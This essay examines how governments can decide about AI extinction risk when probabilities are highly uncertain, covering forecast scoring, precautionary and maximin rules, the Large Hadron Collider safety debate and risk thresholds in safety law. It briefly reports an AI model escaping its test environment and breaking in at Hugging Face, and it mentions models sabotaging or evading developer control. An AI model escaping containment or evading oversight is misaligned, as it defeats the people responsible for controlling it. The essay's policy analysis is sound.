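In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far, but there are too few to establish a good trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, because the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some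 researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it would match the brain's, and making further assumptions about the brain. Even if their estimates were right, they wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons, they found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Forecasters should also allow for the possibility that their whole approach is wrong, as Bostrom has argued. They can't use a model to estimate the chance that the same model is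 wrong, so they have to guess how much to allow.

### Whether a good record is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at forecasting other events is a weak reason to trust a forecast of AI extinction. People trust some forecasters without understanding their reasons, because those forecasters have often been right. In the same way, though, few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, more technically, that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks enormously and still have a record that looks almost perfect.

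The argument concerns two common ways of scoring forecasts. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is a squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets a logarithmic score of −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, where higher is better. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64, where lower is better.

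Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know the true probabilities, but F reports them exactly, while G reports anything below 1% as 1%. G therefore overstates a 1 in a million risk by a factor of 10,000.

This barely worsens G's scores. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by only 0.007 on average, and F's Brier score is better by 0.00008. Only 1 event in 100 has a probability below 1%, and the two forecasters do equally well on the rest.

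If G's lowest forecast is ε, a share ε of events fall below it. For those events, F's average advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, the average advantage is therefore proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. When ε is 1%, it is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score.

Luck easily hides differences this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to show, this has to be much smaller than the advantage itself. The number of forecasts must therefore grow in proportion to

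1/ε⁴ = 100 million under the logarithmic score

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion under the Brier score

These figures are orders of magnitude that omit constants. With the constants included, it takes about two billion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about two trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster systematically exaggerates rare risks.

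This is too strong, because the huge numbers come from giving F and G different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on every event with a probability of 1% or more, so the luck on those events would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them would be on events below the 1% floor. A researcher could save effort by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is 1 in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

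Researchers can identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks in general, but they can't check whether someone who is accurate about rare floods and bank failures is also accurate about AI extinction. This is the problem of the aliens again, and it doesn't depend on how forecasts are scored.

### Why the estimates might be too high

A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Even when the forecast isn't zero, underestimating a small risk can hurt the score more than overestimating one. Calling a 1% risk 1 in a million lowers the average score by about 0.08, while calling a 1 in a million risk 1% lowers it by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who have only a rough range in mind should report a figure near the top of it.

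The penalties can also favour low figures. Calling a 1% risk 10% incurs about five times the penalty of calling it 0.1%. Both scores reward reporting the average of the range, as Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million should report about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But for a decision based on expected value, the average is the right figure, because a person with those beliefs faces a 0.5% chance.

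Their concern about who makes the forecasts is harder to answer. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, stating a high P(doom) can also show commitment. Many of the forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. Combining many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. If election forecasters consistently favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal it, but there are no repeated outcomes against which to check forecasts of human extinction from AI.

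Tournaments can score long-range forecasts without waiting decades by rewarding forecasters for predicting what others will say. This has worked well for questions about COVID-19 policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it could mislead when applied to AI risk. Once a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters can score well by staying close to it, so their estimates might converge without any new evidence.

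There could also be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor find them less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that bans something because of a forecast should explain the forecast, since people can't ignore the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Companies and researchers would lose something valuable because of a danger that they may reasonably doubt, and they can't examine the reasoning if they are told only that a forecaster with a good record put the probability at 5%.

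In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that cost-benefit analysis has no obvious way to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. They think the principle already matters in practice. Some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates believed that the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds.

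Probabilities can also confuse the officials who use them. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise numbers, and policymakers then take only a vague fear from those numbers.

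But a government can explain a restriction without using a probability of extinction. It can point to something people can check, such as the OpenAI model's escape and break-in at Hugging Face. That incident is a reason to require stronger containment, even though it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

The principle is also incomplete, because it covers burdens imposed by governments but not risks imposed by companies. If the people building a system think it might kill everyone, others can reasonably object to being exposed to that risk on the basis of the company's own guess that things will probably go well, and a government that does nothing rejects that objection.

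### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to address the danger, through policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whether the risk is high or negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can keep under control without drastic measures. On this view, the chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe is a "speculative risk", meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that further research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast speculative risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mainly from events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would help much less.

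They also doubt that anyone can predict the effects of AI policies well enough for cost-benefit analysis. For example, limiting who can build powerful AI might lower the risk or raise it. It might keep the technology from terrorists, but it might also leave everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws and give fewer researchers the access they need to study safety.

The alternative they prefer is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They think three groups of measures would help whatever happens:

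- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press;
- building expertise in government and funding research on AI risks;
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

They also recommend a fourth group of measures, which includes promoting competition and releasing open models. They admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

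Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI's effects on society are harder to predict than its abilities. Most observers were surprised that chatbots harmed some users' mental health, while the election manipulation that many predicted did not happen. They want institutions that can adapt quickly and warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

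Narayanan and Kapoor's most recent statement of this position, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. He finds their account of its economic effects convincing but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, partly because even developers don't know what new abilities will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor define an extraordinary measure by three features: it acts on harms that are expected but not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be.

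This leaves room for some controls. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips modest, and they allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a while. But they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction would delay wider access by months at most. They would use that time to find weaknesses, with the help of AI, in the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They concede that this requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly, and that the government has so far done little to improve resilience.

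### Whether uncertainty is a reason to hold back

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) denies that speculative risks are a separate category. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within about two to ten years. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the annual risk of dying in one. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers the difference one of degree.

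The AI Futures Project also compares the argument with one about COVID-19 from early 2020. On 3 March, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated from the virus's rapid growth and another that trusted that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess that the conditions for a pandemic were in place. It objects to the idea that anyone who is uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. The example favors the group's case, since many other scares have come to nothing, including the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the group itself mentions. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't recommend acting as if AI were safe, so the objection applies only to their resistance to restrictions.

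The 2024 essay ends by saying that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Its reasons are plausible, but it offers no reference class or tested theory for that claim either. If nobody can say whether the risk is 1% or 1 in a million, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it. It can still be argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, but placing it there doesn't make the risk any smaller.

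Doing nothing also depends on a probability, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose that halting the training of the most advanced models for a year would cost the United States $500 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If each of 330 million American lives is worth $10 million, they are worth $3.3 quadrillion in total, and the halt is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.15%. A government that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It may have other reasons to refuse, such as doubting that the halt would remove a tenth of the risk. But the lack of a reliable probability can't be the whole reason, because the government has no reliable probability to support continuing either.

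*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a much lower bar for action, arguing that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. The 1% is the chance of building such technology, so the chance of extinction could be far smaller.

### Deciding with a range

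People who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to show how much a single figure can leave out. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Those sides suggest that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, but you can only be sure that it is between 1/6, if no unseen side has a star, and 4/6, if all of them do. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which measures how much the evidence against the outcome leaves open.

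An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have complete evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Another expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against it and the rest unknown. This expert also says 25%, because the known evidence is split one to three, but Belief is now 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is. He thinks governments might act more aggressively if Plausibility is very high, so admitting ignorance could strengthen the case for action.

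His method doesn't improve the underlying judgments, and he admits that it is also an attempt to quantify the unknowable. The results can depend heavily on how an analyst combines the answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

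A range of probabilities is enough for a decision when the same choice is best throughout the range. Suppose the risk of AI killing everyone is between 0.01% and 10%, and a government is considering three measures. The effects and costs in the table are invented, and each life is again worth $10 million.

| Measure | Effect on the risk | Value of that effect if the risk is 0.01% | Value if the risk is 10% | Break-even risk |
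|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and incident reporting, costing $1 billion | Falls by a hundredth | $3.3 billion gained | $3.3 trillion gained | 0.003% |
| A year's halt to training, costing $500 billion | Falls by a tenth | $33 billion gained | $33 trillion gained | 0.15% |
| Promoting open models, bringing $50 billion in benefits | Rises by a hundredth | $3.3 billion lost | $3.3 trillion lost | 0.15% |

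The warning system is worth buying at both ends of the range, so the government doesn't need to know where in the range the risk lies. At the bottom of the range, the halt costs 15 times what it is worth, but at the top it is worth 66 times its cost. Because the break-even point falls inside the range, the government can't decide on the halt from the range alone.

It can't settle the third decision either. If open models would make a superintelligent AI even slightly harder to control, promoting them is a good policy at a risk of 0.01% and a terrible one at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of measures therefore fails their own test of doing no harm across the range, unless they can show that open models affect the risk less than this or that the top of the range is too high.

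The range also needs a defence. If the lowest reasonable figure were 1 in a million instead of 0.01%, the warning system would be worth only $33 million at that figure and would no longer pass. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" measures avoid this problem to the extent that they also help with ordinary cyberattacks, pandemics and failures of government, since those benefits don't depend on the chance of extinction.

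When the break-even point is inside the range, one option is to take an average. If the risk is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between 0.01% and 10%, the median is about 0.3% and the mean about 1.4%. Both are above 0.15%, so the halt would pass, but the gap between them can matter for other decisions. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor could object to any average, because it requires another guess about how the risk is spread across the range.

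The government could also try to learn more before deciding. It would only need good evidence of whether the risk is above or below 0.15%, not a precise estimate. *AI as Normal Technology* treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, and recommends monitoring how people use AI and funding joint research by people who disagree about the danger.

Some people who take superintelligence more seriously also want policies that don't rely on one forecast. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which course is best. The strategy includes emergency plans for a crisis and technology to verify possible international agreements. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, argues for making resilience and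 risk management central to national AI strategy. Keeping options open has limits, though, because a government that waits for more evidence is choosing not to halt AI development in the meantime, and the danger could arrive before the evidence does.

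## The view that precaution should take over where odds are unknown

A government that can't say whether a risk is 0.01% or 10%, and can't safely wait to find out, may still know how badly each option could turn out. Some philosophers and legal scholars think it can decide on that basis, at least when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

### Choosing by the worst case

The simplest rule of this kind is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, maximin favours the second option, because being slapped is better than being shot. If you knew that the first would almost certainly get you $100 and the second would almost certainly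 get you the slap, you might well choose the first.

The rule is therefore mainly for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%, but dividing catastrophe into extinction and permanent dictatorship raises it to 67%.

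The precautionary principle is a looser idea with a longer history in law. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would object to that version. A stronger version treats the uncertainty as a reason to act, and maximin is one way to make it precise.

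*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: pessimism about unknown probabilities, and giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone with only the first reason should become less cautious as good evidence of safety comes in, while someone with the second might still want strong precautions against a small, well-measured risk.

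### When the rule is reasonable

Gardiner defends maximin only under certain conditions, three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk;
- the risky option has outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the threat is realistic.

AI clearly meets the third condition, but the second is harder to meet. People who expect AI to cure diseases or end poverty care greatly about those gains, and Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. Gardiner's conditions might support a precaution that sacrifices little, such as testing a model before release, but they don't support giving up advanced AI altogether unless its benefits turn out to be small.

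The conditions could also make the rule trivial. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and might prevent a catastrophe, nearly any decision method would lead us to take it. To be useful, a precautionary rule has to guide decisions where safety requires large sacrifices.

Sunstein therefore replaces the second condition with a rough cost-benefit analysis that doesn't use probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with unknown odds, maximin would require a ban, which seems foolish when the possible loss is so small. If the worst case were the death of millions and the possible gain were modest, a ban would make much more sense.

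The number of hazards also matters. A society that faced 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown odds could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for dangers that are terrible but not catastrophic, including some with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst cases are so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating them anyway. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails".

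A risk has a fat tail when probabilities fall slowly as losses grow. If a loss ten times as large is always only five times less likely, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change could have this effect, because people have too little data on extreme outcomes to rule out a fat tail. His result depends on losses having no upper limit. If extinction is the worst that can happen and someone puts a finite value on avoiding it, the expected loss is finite, though it may depend almost entirely on the value chosen.

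An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. Sunstein is more guarded. He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually put some limits on a probability. But where the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

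### When every option could end badly

Precautions can cause disasters too. Sunstein objects in *Paralyzing Principle* that a principle forbidding all serious risks would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing. A country that halts AI development might leave a less careful one to build the most dangerous systems. It might also lack a vaccine that AI would have designed in time to stop a pandemic. Even without such disasters, delay would postpone any benefits. If both continuing and halting could end in human extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

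The usual reply is to consider only realistic threats. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis that serious harm could occur, even if the likelihood is remote. One can meet this test by showing that an activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation, peer-reviewed if necessary, of how the harm would happen.

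Limiting precaution to realistic threats rules out far-fetched stories such as Balfour's, in which paying a brewery's electricity bill would supposedly save humanity from a plague. Loss of control over AI is a much more realistic threat. Researchers have described how it could happen, and the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment did a small part of what they describe. But some dangers of delaying AI are realistic too. Pandemics have killed millions of people, and AI could plausibly help prevent the next one. The limit therefore removes bad arguments on both sides, but it can still leave a possible catastrophe whether or not AI is delayed.

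A temporary delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban because people can end it if they learn that AI is safe or that they urgently need it. The main danger is that a disaster AI could have prevented strikes before they end the delay. Someone who prefers a delay because it can be reversed and extinction can't is still judging that such a disaster during those few years is less likely than one caused by AI. Maximin ignores likelihood, so it can't support that judgement. It works best for precautions that have no catastrophic worst case, such as reporting incidents or containing models more securely during tests.

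Deciding which threats are realistic also requires a rough judgement of probability. Two people could accept the same rule but apply it differently because only one of them finds a story about AI credible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be lower when the possible harm is greater. It responds to the worry that this would prohibit almost anything by arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade anyone who thinks the true probability is tiny, but they need to argue for that view, as particle physicists have had to do in their own field.

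### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, people worried about three kinds of disaster. The collisions might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. They might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all life in its path. Or they might create microscopic black holes that stayed inside the Earth and slowly consumed it.

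A safety argument can be flawed even when its conclusion appears to be right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes such a case at an American particle collider. The standard argument for safety was that cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can produce, constantly strike the Earth and the Moon without destroying them. Physicists had put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, only people on planets that had escaped them would be left to look at the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year.

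The case for the LHC also changed, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*. In the early 2000s, physicists calculated that if space has hidden dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's 2003 safety study accepted that black holes could appear but relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that such small ones would evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes evaporate, although he thought physics would have to be very weird if they didn't.

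Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano then worked out what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. In most of the cases they considered, the black holes would take billions of years to become dangerous, but in a universe with five dimensions the minimum was only 300,000 years. The Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays couldn't rule this out, because any black holes the rays made might fly straight through the planet, while some of those from the LHC could stay. Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars, that were dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have destroyed those stars long ago.

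Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would pose no risk "of any significance". A group of CERN physicists who reviewed their work wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. Johnson notes that the description of the risk had gone from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible without any new evidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford.

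Opponents asked several courts to stop the machine. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, so no judge had ruled on the physics when Johnson wrote. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint on grounds much like the plausibility test. The court held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the disaster, however large the feared harm.

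Johnson thinks courts should be ready to do more. A judge can't check the physics, and almost every expert witness either works in the field or fears the machine. But a judge can ask how likely it is that the underlying theory is defective, or that the scientists made mistakes or were careless or biased.

### What a one-in-a-billion claim is worth

A safety argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues put this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it isn't. Then

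P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The first term is the risk the experts calculated, multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

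(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Actual risk when the report claims 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
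| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Replacing 1 in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would leave the first three rows almost unchanged. Once a calculated risk is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it, reducing it further adds no reassurance. To lower the total risk, the experts have to make a flaw less likely or show that the danger is small even if their main argument fails.

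Serious flaws in research papers are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The analysis of strange matter at the American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

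For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted further analysis before the project went ahead.

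The chance of disaster given a flaw is the weakest part of the method, because it is a guess. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as happened at the American collider. A bad proof that dropping a pencil is safe doesn't make dropping it dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. The LHC's critics did have a mechanism, but it required black holes to form, fail to evaporate, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. A physicist could reasonably have put the chance of all four far below 0.15%.

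Independent arguments are the best remedy. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's work had something like this structure. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge. The LHC's black holes could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes lost their charge quickly. If black holes are both stable and neutral after all, the survival of the white dwarfs still counts against the dangerous kind. But arguments that share a theory can fail together, so multiplying their chances of failure would understate the risk.

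The Large Hadron Collider has been running close to full energy since 2015 without incident. This counts against the calculation by the chemist and chaos theorist Otto Rössler that a black hole might destroy the Earth in a little over five years, but it is hardly any evidence against a black hole that would take 300,000 years to do so.

The formula makes little difference if the calculated risk is already a few per cent, so it barely affects most published estimates for AI. It matters for an estimate of 1 in a billion, which requires near certainty in an argument about a technology that nobody fully understands. Uncertainty about arguments also lowers estimates close to 100%. If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.99%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is 10% if so, the total falls to about 91%.

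### Limits in safety engineering

Safety regulators can't demand zero risk, so some set limits on how much is tolerable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains HSE's approach, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also applies to nuclear sites. The nuclear figures below come from ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). All risks are per year.

| Event | Highest tolerable risk | Broadly acceptable risk |
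|---|---|---|
| A worker dies because of the job | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| A member of the public dies because of a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident at a major industrial site kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |
| Accidents at a nuclear site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Regulators normally forbid a risk above the upper limit, whatever its benefits. Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. No formula defines "grossly", but ONR starts from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. An operator might then have to spend up to £10 million on a measure with £1 million of expected safety benefits. This rule combines cost-benefit analysis with precaution, since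 it uses probabilities but requires more safety than weighing costs and benefits equally would.

The limits are less scientific than they look. HSE derived the figure for 50 deaths from the risk ministers would tolerate around the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Most of the nuclear targets are policy, not law. HSE also warns that its figures for large accidents may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

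Even so, they show how unusual the forecasts for AI are. The expert panel's 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 is about 1 in 1,200 a year. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 12,000 a year, just inside the limit for the public. If it killed everyone, the risk would be about eight times the limit. The forecast annual probability is also about 80 times the highest that ONR tolerates for accidents killing 100 people at a nuclear site, and the catastrophe would kill at least eight million times as many. ONR's figure covers a single site and the AI forecast covers a worldwide industry, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

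### What AI laws and companies use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

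SB 53's threshold of 50 people is close to the one HSE uses for industrial sites. But HSE also requires that such an accident be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year, while SB 53 doesn't define "material" with a number. Large developers must publish their own safety frameworks and, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill, send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. Each company therefore decides how much risk is acceptable and tells the public how it decided.

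The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They must also say in advance how much risk they would accept, though the code sets no maximum. They may give their estimates as percentages or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

AI companies' frameworks mostly use capabilities as a substitute for probabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in areas such as biology and hacking. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no acceptable probability of causing it. xAI's 2025 framework does include numerical limits, for example that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests in a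 test, but these limits measure the model's behavior rather than the probability of a catastrophe. In a 2025 report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models might sabotage human control as very low but not negligible.

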